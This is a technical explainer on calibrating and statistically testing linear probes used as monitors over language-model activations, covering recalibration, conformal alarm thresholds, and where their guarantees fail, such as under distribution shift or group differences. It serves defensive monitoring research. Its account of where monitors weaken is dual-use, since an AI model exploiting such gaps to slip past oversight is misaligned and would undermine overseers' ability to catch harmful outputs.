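A well-chosen ridge penalty brings a probe's scores close to calibration if the data satisfy the theory's assumptions. A developer needs held-out labelled examples to check whether they do. Recalibration uses such examples to convert each logit into a better probability, leaving the probe unchanged. Because the conversion depends only on the logit, it can't separate two examples that have the same score, so it doesn't improve the ranking. If a monitor only needs an alarm that rarely goes off on harmless text, the developer can set the threshold using negative examples alone.

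### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling is a second logistic regression whose only input is the probe's logit z:

p = σ(Az + B)

A slope A below 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme, and the intercept B corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T, so A = 1/T and B = 0. Without an intercept, it can't undo the shift that balanced training causes when positives are rare.

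Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a smooth curve. It sorts the held-out examples by logit and starts with their labels as probabilities. Wherever the sequence falls, it merges the neighbouring examples and gives them their average. For example, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The second and third examples now have the same score, so isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking.

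*Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that Platt's formula is exact if the logits of each class are normally distributed with the same variance. The slope is then the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. If harmful messages have an average logit of 3 and harmless ones −3, both with a standard deviation of 3, the right slope is 6/9, or 0.67. For other distributions, Platt scaling can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data, as an example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows.

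Isotonic regression has a calibration guarantee that holds for any distribution, according to *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025). But it easily fits noise when there are few labels. In the example above, it assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 from five labels. Platt scaling has a similar problem if the held-out examples are separable, because the best slope is then infinite. To avoid this, Platt replaced the labels with slightly softer targets, (n₊ + 1)/(n₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(n₋ + 2) for negatives. With 20 held-out examples of each class, the targets are 0.955 and 0.045.

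### Why the labels must be new

Platt scaling can push all scores towards 0 or 1 if a developer fits its slope and intercept on the probe's own training data. If those data are separable, a probe with a weak enough ridge penalty gets every training example right. Raising the slope then always lowers the loss, so Platt scaling would undo the effect of the penalty.

If the data are not separable and the probe has no penalty, Platt scaling on the training data changes nothing. The probe's coefficients already minimize the training loss, so Platt scaling fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. But in the earlier example with five training examples per dimension, the slope that calibrates new examples is about 0.38.

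### Angular calibration

Li and Sur propose a correction that needs very few held-out labels. It applies the earlier formula for the fraction of positives at each logit, using an estimate of the angle θ between the learned and the true direction. For balanced classes, the steps are:

1. Divide the logit by R, its standard deviation across examples, which unlabelled activations are enough to estimate.
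2. Multiply the result by cos θ.
3. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation sin θ.
4. Multiply by the signal strength γ, apply the sigmoid, and average over the noise.

A less accurate direction requires more noise. If θ is zero, there is no noise and only the scale changes. At 90°, the logit has no effect, and every example's predicted probability is the overall share of positives.

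Li and Sur prove that, for Gaussian activations, the formula's calibration error goes to zero as d and n grow in proportion, whatever their ratio. The formula computes the average true probability among examples with a given logit. That average minimizes squared error, log loss and every other Bregman divergence, so no other function of the logit comes closer to the true probabilities by any of these measures.

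The difficult step is to estimate θ without knowing the true direction. Li and Sur use an estimator by the statistician Pierre Bellec. For uncorrelated activations with variance 1, it is essentially the following. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ be the training residuals, r² their average square, and s the influence of a training example on its own logit. Then compute

g = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢ + v ŵ,  v = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ / (1 + s cᵢ),  cᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

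The sum over residuals contains some of the true direction, some of the learned direction with a negative sign, and noise. Adding vŵ cancels the learned part, so g is a multiple of the true direction plus noise. The angle follows from

cos²θ ≈ (g·ŵ − s r²)² / [ R² (‖g‖² − κ r²) ]

Here κr² is the expected squared length of the noise, and s r² is the part of g·ŵ that arises because each example pulled its own logit towards its label. For the unpenalized probe with five examples per dimension, the formula and the theory both give 32°. If the activations are correlated, the developer first has to transform them using their covariance matrix, which requires many unlabelled texts. The formula gives only the square of cos θ, so Li and Sur use a small labelled holdout to determine the sign of cos θ.

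The method was tested on simulated data with 1,000 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and γ = 3, using a probe with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5. The estimated covariance between the learned and true scores was 0.436, against a true value of 0.453, and the recalibrated scores matched the observed frequencies well. Platt scaling calibrated the probe with 20,000 held-out examples but not with 100. In 5,000 repetitions, a holdout of 100 gave the wrong sign only 0.89% of the time.

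The fit on the large holdout is equivalent to a logit slope of 1.02 and an intercept of 0.54. Because the slope is close to 1, the ridge penalty had already set the scale about right, and the scores mainly needed an intercept. The experiment is therefore a mild test of whether the method can correct overconfidence.

### When Platt scaling gives the same answer

Platt scaling approaches the angular correction as the holdout grows, if the labels follow a probit model. Averaging a normal distribution function over normal noise gives another normal distribution function with a gentler slope, so Platt's formula has exactly the right shape. The sigmoid is close enough for this to hold approximately, with the slope

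A ≈ (γ cos θ / R) / √(1 + πγ² sin²θ / 8)

For the unpenalized probe with five examples per dimension, this is 0.476/1.25, the slope of 0.38 given above. Platt scaling therefore estimates from labels what angular calibration calculates from θ, R and γ. Platt scaling doesn't require the developer to know γ, whereas Li and Sur assume that the exact relationship between true logit and probability is known.

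Li and Sur also tried real features, including image and sentence embeddings from pretrained networks. The angle estimator was unstable on these features, so they simulated the labels and gave their method the true angle. The table shows the average calibration gap. The headings for Platt scaling and isotonic regression include the number of held-out labels.

| Features | n | d | None | Angular, true angle | Platt, 100 | Platt, 500 | Isotonic, 100 | Isotonic, 500 |
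|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-34 | 300 | 512 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Newsgroup posts, MiniLM | 800 | 384 | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.081 |
| Molecules, ChemBERTa | 800 | 768 | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Average of 20 tabular datasets | Various | Various | 0.143 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.038 |

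The comparison favours the angular method by giving it the true angle and the true link, which nobody knows for a real probe. Language model activations have very unequal variances and occasional extreme values, which could easily cause the same instability. For now, Platt scaling is the more practical choice. It also did slightly better than isotonic regression on average, especially with only 100 labels.

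### How precise is a Platt slope?

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derived a formula for the standard error of a Platt slope, which medical statisticians call the calibration slope. With m held-out examples and a share q of positives, the standard error as a fraction of the slope is

√( 1 / (2 q (1 − q) m Φ⁻¹(AUC)²) + 2/m )

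where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula assumes normal logits with equal variance in both classes. In simulations at an AUC of 0.8, it understated the standard error by up to about 10%.

The next table applies it to balanced classes, an AUC of 0.8 and a true slope of 0.38. The last column shows the corrected probability for a probe score of 0.95, ignoring any error in the intercept. The true value is 75%.

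| Held-out examples | Standard error, share of slope | 95% range of the slope | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 0.15–0.61 | 61–86% |
| 100 | 22% | 0.22–0.54 | 65–83% |
| 200 | 16% | 0.26–0.50 | 69–81% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.33–0.43 | 72–78% |

Recalibrating such an overconfident probe with even 50 labels is very likely to improve the score. But if a tuned penalty has already calibrated the probe, so that the true slope is 1, Platt scaling with 50 labels could turn a correct probability of 95% into anything from 76% to 99%. A developer with so few held-out labels should keep the original scores unless the estimated slope is clearly different from 1.

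When positives are rare, the precision of a calibration estimate depends more on the number of positives than on the total number of examples. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated a perfectly calibrated model for diagnosing blood clots. With about 100 positives among 461 patients, the 95% interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46, and doubling the sample reduced it only to 0.33. Calibration plots are noisy too. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 calibration curves for a model whose probabilities are correct by construction. Each curve is based on 100 simulated patients, and the curves differ only because of sampling.

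### One split or several

The probe can't train on held-out labels, so holding them out makes its ranking worse. With 4,096 dimensions and each class average at distance μ = 2 from the boundary, the earlier classifier based on class averages has an accuracy of 86% with 400 training examples, 83% with 300 and 79% with 200. Holding out 100 of 400 labels thus lowers accuracy by three percentage points, and the Platt slope still has a standard error of over 20%.

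Cross-fitting uses every label for both training and calibration. The developer divides the data into, say, five folds and trains five probes, each on four of the folds. Each probe then scores the fold it has not seen.

By default, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* fits a separate correction for each of five probes, using the fold that probe wasn't trained on, and averages the five corrected probabilities. With 400 labels, each correction is fitted to only 80, but averaging evens out some of the errors. Averaging may also improve the ranking of examples a little because it combines five probes with slightly different directions, an effect separate from recalibration.

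The alternative is to pool all 400 unseen logits, fit one slope and intercept, and apply them to a final probe trained on all the data. This estimates the slope more precisely, but for the fold probes, which are trained on less data than the final probe. Without a penalty, that difference can matter a lot, because the right slope is 0.38 with five examples per dimension and 0.65 with ten. A developer who used two folds and trained the final probe on ten examples per dimension would apply a slope of about 0.38 instead of 0.65, so a score of 0.95 would become 75% when it should become 87%. Ten folds and a well-tuned penalty make this mismatch much smaller.

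Cross-fitting can slightly change a measured AUC. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied two-fold Platt scaling to probabilities that language models reported in words or numbers, not to probes. The mean squared error of the probabilities fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without task-specific training, and by at most 0.007 for three models with such training. The small changes in ranking arose because the two folds had different corrections, which can reorder examples from different folds. The AUC is therefore best computed within each fold.

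### Expectation consistency

Temperature scaling normally chooses T by minimizing the log loss on held-out data. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) instead propose choosing T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class, so a score of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.9.

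In the earlier example of 400 messages with tripled logits, the average confidence is 97.5%, but the probe is right only 80.5% of the time. Dividing the logits by 3 lowers the average confidence to 80.6%, so expectation consistency gives a T of almost exactly 3. Average confidence always falls as T rises, so only one T matches the accuracy, and a simple search finds it.

On eight combinations of image dataset and neural network, temperature scaling and expectation consistency gave nearly identical results. In one combination, they reduced the average calibration gap from 14% to 2.6% and 2.2%, respectively. Clarté and colleagues also compared the two rules for logistic regression in the proportional regime. When the labels followed a logistic model, the calibration gaps differed by only about 0.01 percentage points. When the true probability was a step function of the true logit, the two temperatures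 differed by about 30% at 20 examples per dimension, and expectation consistency gave better calibration.

Expectation consistency is a reasonable alternative when the sigmoid may have the wrong shape, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. With 100 held-out examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, and this error carries over to T. The method also guarantees only that the average is right, so scores can still be too high for some examples and too low for others.

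### Setting an alarm from negatives alone

A developer who wants at most 1% of harmless messages to trigger an alarm needs neither calibrated probabilities nor positive examples. The method is to score m held-out negatives and compare each new message x with them:

p-value = (1 + number of held-out negatives scoring at least as high as x) / (m + 1)

The alarm goes off if the p-value is at most 0.01. With 999 held-out negatives, this happens when no more than 9 of them score at least as high as the new message. If the new message is harmless, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 10 places trigger the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%, or less if there are ties.

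This is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out scores into guarantees. It requires exchangeability, which means that swapping held-out and new negatives does not change the probability of the data. Independent examples from the same source are exchangeable. The guarantee does not require Gaussian activations or a low d/n, and it holds even for a useless probe. A high d/n only reduces the share of harmful messages that the alarm catches.

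The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the sets of negatives that the developer might have drawn. With only 99 negatives, the alarm goes off for messages that score above all of them. The false positive rate is above 1% for 37% of such sets, and above 3% for about 5% of them.

To be 95% confident that one particular threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below a target, a developer needs more negatives. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms among m independent negatives would be 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 299. Zero false alarms in 299 negatives therefore support a rate below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 negatives with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, supporting a rate below 1% takes 473 negatives instead of 299.

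The same calculation applies if the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 299 negatives. The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm extends this to thresholds at lower-ranked scores. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* uses the algorithm to set the threshold from held-out negatives, which leaves the held-out positives for measuring how many the classifier misses.

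In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal thresholds on classifiers that flag phishing and spam from the text of emails. They set the threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. For the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the conformal threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data, but it caught 88% of malicious emails instead of 94%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression left the false positive rate at 4.0%.

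The difference was much smaller for BERT, an older language model that Bista and colleagues trained for the task. Its rate fell from 0.8% to 0.6%, and it still caught over 99% of malicious emails. They attribute the contrast to Claude's scores, which took only 11 distinct values. A probe's logits are continuous, so the BERT result is probably the better guide to how probes behave.

### Where the guarantee fails

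If harmless traffic changes, the false positive rate can rise. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new distributions of harmless traffic differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the rate is at most the target plus ε. A 5% shift could therefore raise a 1% rate to 6%.

The probe may also rank the new traffic less well. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Performance fell substantially for most pairs of training and test tasks, and training on all the other tasks did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues explore conformal prediction as a cautious way to use such probes on new tasks. The conformal guarantee still requires held-out negatives exchangeable with those of the new task,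 so a developer should collect some from that task.

The overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of messages. Suppose 5% of harmless messages are about computer security, and the alarm flags 10% of these but about 0.5% of other harmless messages. The overall rate is about 1%, but people who ask about security get flagged about 20 times as often as everyone else. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that no method can guarantee the right rate for every individual prompt from a finite sample without strong assumptions. A developer can set a separate threshold for each important group, but each group then needs a few hundred negatives of its own.

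Unlabelled traffic is an easy source of negatives, but it may contain some positives. These tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold. This keeps the false positive rate below the target, but the alarm misses more harmful messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the target rate is 0.1%, harmful messages could account for most of the highest scores, and the alarm would miss many messages like them. Someone should check the highest-scoring examples by hand.

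### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal risk control extends the same approach to other errors. As *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) explains, it keeps the expected value of a loss below a target, as long as the loss is bounded and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The share of harmful messages that an alarm misses meets both conditions. Controlling it requires held-out harmful messages, and having fewer of them weakens the guarantee. With 20, the lowest average miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/21, or about 5%.

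A related method, Learn then Test, gives a guarantee for the particular threshold chosen. The developer lists candidate thresholds from safest to riskiest. Starting with the safest, they calculate the chance of seeing so few errors among m examples if the true error rate were at the limit. With zero errors and a limit of 1%, this chance is 0.99ᵐ, as before. If the chance is below 5%, the threshold passes and the developer tests the next one. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance, testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee.

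In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to linear probes used to decide when a reasoning model can stop thinking. They divided 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions into 500 for training the probes, 450 for setting the threshold and 50 for testing. For each step of the model's reasoning, they averaged the last-layer activations and compressed them to 256 dimensions. One probe estimated whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped at that step, and another estimated whether that answer would match the one it would give after its full reasoning.

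On the test questions, the probes cut the number of thinking tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. The probe for matching answers was well calibrated at target error rates below 10%, but the probe for correct answers exceeded its target error rates. Wu and colleagues explain that their method assumes longer thinking eventually makes the risk small enough, but some test questions were too hard for the model at any length. With only 50 test questions, small deviations from the target could also be due to chance.

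The savings fell to at most 20% when the same probes were used on three other benchmarks, where exchangeability was doubtful. The probe for matching answers generally stayed within its error targets, but the probe for correct answers was again overconfident.

In the two-stage design described earlier, a language model reviews the probe's least certain cases. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* warns that checking each stage separately doesn't automatically control the risk of the whole system. The simplest solution is to run the held-out negatives through both stages and count the false alarms at the end.

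## When can conclusions be drawn about a probe's direction or coefficients?

Recalibration and conformal thresholds use only a probe's scores. Researchers who study what a model represents often want to interpret the coefficients as well. They may want to claim that:

- a particular coordinate of the residual stream matters for the concept,
- the concept's direction has a component along a known feature, such as negation,
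- two probes found the same direction, or
- the activations contain information about the concept at all.

The last claim requires only a test on held-out examples. The other three also require an estimate of how far the learned coefficients may be from the true ones, and the standard errors from ordinary software don't provide one when d is comparable to n.

### Why single coordinates are seldom the right target

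Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through learned matrices. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's outputs the same, apart from details of its normalization layers, but would change what each coordinate means. Suppose the true logit is x₁ + x₂. After a rotation to the coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, the logit is √2 times the first coordinate and does not depend on the second. Coordinates are more meaningful inside feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

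Tests on single coordinates also have little power when the signal is spread out. Suppose 600 balanced examples have 4,096 independent, standardized coordinates that contribute equally to a true logit with γ² = 5. In each coordinate, the true class means differ by only 0.02, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.08. A test at the 5% level would flag each coordinate about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an irrelevant one. A probe that combines all 4,096 estimated differences would classify about 56% of new examples correctly, and 1,000 held-out examples would be enough to distinguish that from guessing.

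A feature direction f, chosen in advance, is often a better target. To test only whether the feature predicts the label, a researcher can compute f·x for every example and fit a logistic regression on that number. Classical standard errors work there because the regression has a single variable. Testing whether the feature contributes anything beyond the rest of the activations is harder. The component f·w of the true coefficient vector measures that contribution.

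### Corrected intervals when d is below n

If the training data are not separable and the probe has no penalty, the theory of the inflation factor α and the coefficient noise τ leads directly to a corrected 95% interval for a true coefficient:

[ ŵⱼ ± 1.96 τ / (√n ρⱼ) ] / α

Here ρⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j given all the other coordinates. Dividing by α removes the inflation, and τ replaces the classical noise estimate. Zhao and colleagues prove that this interval is valid for Gaussian activations with any covariance. For a feature direction f of length 1, f·ŵ replaces ŵⱼ, and ρⱼ becomes the standard deviation of f·x given all components of x perpendicular to f.

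In the earlier simulations with 800 dimensions and 4,000 examples, α is 1.499, τ is 4.744 and √n ρⱼ is 1. For a fitted coefficient of 8, software would report a standard error of about 3.9 and an interval from 0.4 to 15.6, which excludes zero. The corrected interval, from −0.9 to 11.5, is shorter because the correction divides by α, but it includes zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested the interval at the same size and signal strength, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring coordinates. Over 100,000 simulated datasets, the 95% interval for one coefficient contained the true value 94.99% of the time. They also simulated 5,000 people with 1,454 correlated genetic variants, each coded as 0, 1 or 2. Although these features are far from Gaussian, the corrected p-values for an irrelevant variant were still accurate.

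The result for feature directions holds only if the researcher chooses f without looking at the labels and f carries only a small share of the signal. If f might itself be the concept's direction, the interval doesn't apply, and it is better to estimate the angle between f and the true direction.

### Estimating the signal strength

Both α and τ depend on the signal strength γ, which is unknown. Sur and Candès estimate it with a method called ProbeFrontier, which uses the boundary between separable and non-separable data:

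1. Draw many random subsets of the training data at each of several sizes.
2. Check with a linear program whether each subset is separable.
3. Find the size n′ at which half of the subsets are separable.
4. Find the γ for which the theoretical boundary equals d/n′.

For example, with 400 dimensions and γ² = 5, the boundary is at d/n ≈ 0.32, so subsets of roughly 1,250 examples should be separable half the time. Sur and Candès applied the method to 6,000 simulated datasets of this kind, each with 4,000 examples. The estimates averaged 2.28 for γ (true value 2.24) and 1.170 for α (true value 1.168). When Zhao and colleagues used estimates of γ and ρⱼ in their intervals, coverage was still 94.8%.

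ProbeFrontier is slow because it solves so many linear programs. The SLOE method of Yadlowsky and colleagues starts instead from R, the standard deviation of the probe's logit on new examples. Since R² = α²γ² + κτ², adding this equation to the three equations for α, τ and s determines γ as well. The training logits can't be used to measure R directly, because each example has pulled its own logit towards its label. Refitting the probe n times, each time without one example, would solve this. SLOE approximates all n held-out logits from a single fit:

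z₋ᵢ ≈ zᵢ − hᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),  hᵢ = xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ

H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss over all n examples, so one matrix inversion is enough. The variance of the approximate held-out logits is the estimate of R². Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true value in the proportional regime.

In the timing experiment, SLOE was about 10 times faster than ProbeFrontier on small datasets and 100 times faster from around 3,000 examples. With 4,000 training examples, the corrected 90% intervals for the true probabilities of test examples had close to 90% coverage at every practical combination of d/n and signal strength, with both Gaussian and simulated genetic features. On the glaucoma data, the corrected p-values for the random variants were close to uniform, as they should be if those variants are irrelevant.

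Probe developers usually have plenty of unlabelled text from the same source, so they can get R even more simply by scoring a few thousand new texts with the probe and taking the standard deviation of the logits. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

All these methods require data that are not separable. If the whole training set is separable, ProbeFrontier gives only a lower limit for γ, and when d/n is above one half it gives no information. Compressing the activations to a few principal components first, as Kale did, can avoid this problem, but the intervals then describe only the part of the direction within those components.

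### Debiased estimates when d exceeds n

A probe with more dimensions than examples needs a penalty, which biases the coefficients. Bellec (2022), in *Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators with bounded p/n*, shows how to remove this bias. The debiased coefficients are

ŵ + (1/v) Cov⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢ

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the activations, eᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ are the training residuals, and v is the same quantity as in angular calibration. The average of eᵢxᵢ measures how much association between labels and activations the penalty kept the probe from fitting. For a ridge penalty it equals λŵ, so the correction is (λ/v) Cov⁻¹ŵ. Suppose λ/v is 1 and two uncorrelated directions have variances of 1 and 0.01. The correction then doubles the coefficient along the first and multiplies the one along the second by 101, because the penalty had suppressed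 the low-variance direction much more.

Each debiased coefficient is approximately a common multiple of the true coefficient plus normal noise with standard deviation

r / (v √n ρⱼ)

where r is the root mean square of the training residuals. A coefficient more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero is significant at the 5% level. Bellec proves that this test has nearly the right error rate for all but a limited number of irrelevant coordinates.

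The test uses only quantities computed from the data, so the researcher doesn't need to know γ or solve a system of equations. Bellec calls such quantities observable adjustments. The test also doesn't require a logistic model, because the theory holds for any relationship between the true logit and the label. Because of this generality, the method estimates only the true direction, not its length, and needs an extra assumption to determine the sign, such as that positive labels become more common as the true logit rises.

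Without a penalty, the residual term in the same theory is zero, so the correction no longer involves the covariance matrix, and the coefficient noise τ is r/v.

With a penalty, the researcher needs the covariance matrix of the activations, which has 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. A few hundred labelled examples can't determine its inverse. But the matrix doesn't involve the labels, so the researcher can estimate it from unlabelled activations, which only requires running the model on more text. For N independent Gaussian activation vectors in d dimensions, the inverse of the estimated matrix is too large on average by a factor of about N/(N − d). With one vector per text, the inverse is about twice as large as it should be for 8,192 texts and 4% too large for 100,000. Multiplying it by 1 − d/N corrects the average. The unlabelled texts should resemble the labelled ones,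 since activations on general web text may vary along quite different directions from activations on deceptive answers, for example.

The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy. The examples must be independent, the activations must be Gaussian, and the label must depend on the activations only through a single linear score. The ratio of the largest to the smallest variance across directions must also stay bounded as d grows. If the jth-largest variance is proportional to 1/j² over 4,096 directions, that ratio is about 17 million. Li and Sur found the related angle estimator unstable on real embeddings, so these intervals shouldn't be trusted on activations without a check. One possible check is to keep the real activations, simulate labels from a logistic model with known coefficients, and count how often the intervals contain those coefficients.

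### Why the bootstrap misleads

The bootstrap seems to avoid such assumptions. It estimates the uncertainty of a coefficient by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested whether it gives correct intervals for a single coefficient in linear regression, using 500 simulated examples. The common versions fail in opposite directions:

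- The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs and creates new outcomes by adding resampled residuals to the fitted values. The fit has already absorbed part of the noise, so under least squares the residuals have only a fraction 1 − d/n of its variance. The 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time at d/n = 0.3, and about 20% of the time at 0.5.
- The pairs bootstrap resamples whole examples. Its intervals became so wide as d/n grew that they were no longer informative.
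- The jackknife, a related method that leaves out one example at a time, overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n) for least squares with Gaussian inputs. At d/n = 0.5, the estimate is twice the true variance.

El Karoui and Purdom propose corrected versions of the bootstrap, but these rely on assumptions about how the data arose, which removes much of its appeal. The pairs bootstrap is the natural choice for a probe, but in logistic regression its resamples can also become separable, as described earlier. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the pairs bootstrap's intervals for predicted probabilities were very wide wherever their coverage approached or exceeded 90%. Resampling also interferes with tuning, because cross-validation can put one copy of a repeated example in the training folds and another in the validation fold, which makes weak penalties look better than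 they are.

The bootstrap still works for problems that are effectively low-dimensional. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) finds that it correctly estimates the uncertainty of the largest variances in a dataset if they are far above the rest, but not the distribution of all the variances. A developer can also bootstrap a finished probe's AUC by resampling only the test examples, because the probe stays fixed and each example contributes one score instead of thousands of coordinates.

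### Permutation tests and sample splitting

A permutation test checks whether the activations contain any information about the labels. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including tuning and layer selection, and records the held-out AUC. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled runs with an AUC at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

If labels and activations are unrelated, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so the permutation test is valid at any d/n and for any distribution. The shuffling must respect the structure of the data, so with contrast pairs, for example, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. A small p-value, like high accuracy on a control task, doesn't show what the probe detects, which could be message length.

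A permutation test is not valid for a single coefficient. The noise in an irrelevant coefficient grows with the total signal in the other coordinates, and shuffling the labels removes that signal, so the shuffled fits understate the noise. At d/n = 0.2, τ is about 2.8 with shuffled labels but 4.7 with real labels and γ² = 5. Comparing the real coefficients with the shuffled ones at the 5% level would flag about a quarter of the irrelevant coordinates, more than twice as many as the faulty classical test would.

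Sample splitting supports more specific claims. The researcher trains the probe on one part of the data and keeps it fixed on the other. For instance, a logistic regression on the held-out part could predict the label from two variables, message length and the probe's logit. A clearly positive coefficient for the logit means the probe captures something beyond length, at least if length has a roughly linear effect on the log-odds. Classical standard errors are adequate because there are only two variables. The conclusion applies to the direction this probe learned, which may still be far from the true direction.

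### Comparing two learned directions

Repeated training can show how far a probe is from the truth. For independent coordinates with equal variance, a learned direction of length 1 is

cos θ · (true direction) + sin θ · (random perpendicular direction)

Two probes trained on separate data have unrelated random parts. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. With d = 4,096, their cosine is typically within about 0.03 of zero. Only the shared true direction therefore contributes to the cosine between the probes, which is about cos²θ, where θ is the angle between each probe and the true direction. The square root of the probes' cosine gives an estimate of cos θ.

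| Cosine between two probes | Cosine of each with the true direction | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 33° |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 72° |

To apply this, a researcher can split the labelled examples in half and train a probe on each half. A probe trained on all the examples will be more accurate than either. For the difference of means, if the two half-data probes have a cosine similarity of S, the squared cosine similarity between the full-data probe and the true direction is about 2S/(1 + S). When S is 0.5, the full-data probe has a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with the true direction.

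The same reasoning applies to probes for different concepts. Their cosine is approximately the cosine between the true directions multiplied by cos θ₁ cos θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between each probe and its true direction. Estimation error alone therefore makes the directions look more different than they are. Suppose two honesty probes trained on separate data have a cosine of 0.5, as do two politeness probes, and an honesty probe and a politeness probe have a cosine of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives an estimated cosine of 0.8 between the true directions.

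This matters most for small datasets. The study of falsehood and impossibility had 85 prompts and 2,560 dimensions. If each class average in the earlier model of two Gaussian clouds is three standard deviations from the boundary, the best possible classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Yet two difference-of-means probes for the same concept, trained on separate sets of 85 examples, would have a cosine of only about 0.23. A low cosine at this sample size is therefore weak evidence that two concepts have different directions.

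Activation coordinates are correlated, so the angle between two probes should take their covariance into account. The easiest way to do this is to score many unlabelled texts with both probes and correlate their logits. The ordinary cosine between the weight vectors can be much lower than this correlation, because the vectors may differ along directions in which activations hardly vary. Such differences barely affect a monitor's scores, but they can matter a great deal for steering, which may push activations along those directions.

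The cos²θ relation fails if the probes share anything besides the true direction. Overlapping training data raise the cosine between probes, as in RAPTOR's stability scores, and so do shared templates or subjects. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed is uninformative because penalized logistic regression has only one solution.

A bias shared by both probes is harder to notice. A ridge penalty suppresses the same low-variance directions in every run. If harmful messages are longer in both halves of the data, both probes will partly learn length. The cosine then measures how close each probe is to the average probe this training procedure would produce, and that average may be far from the concept's direction.

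### Decodable and used

The model may not use a probe's direction, even if that direction is estimated perfectly. Suppose two coordinates both equal 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but only the first affects later layers. A ridge probe gives them equal weights, and more data won't change that. Half of the probe's logit then comes from a coordinate that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

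The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the direction along which the model writes it. In the earlier example of shared noise, the second coordinate is pure noise and the best probe subtracts it from the first, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the model writes it along (1, 0), which is also the direction of the difference between the class averages. Steering along the probe's direction would change the second coordinate too, which could have side effects.

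Finding out whether the model uses a probe's direction requires an intervention. A researcher can add the direction to the activations, remove the activations' component along it, or replace that component with its value from another prompt. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so the researcher should compare the effect on the model's behaviour with the effect of random directions that change the activations by a similar amount.

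Estimation error also weakens interventions. If the learned direction is θ = 45° from the true one, a push of length 10 along it moves the activations 7.1 units along the true direction and 7.1 units along an unrelated one. If activations vary equally in all directions, removing the learned direction leaves half of the variance of the true logit in place. The model may then behave as before even though it uses the concept. The same can happen if the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere. Repeating the intervention with probes trained on separate data helps identify side effects of the unrelated component, which differs from probe to probe.
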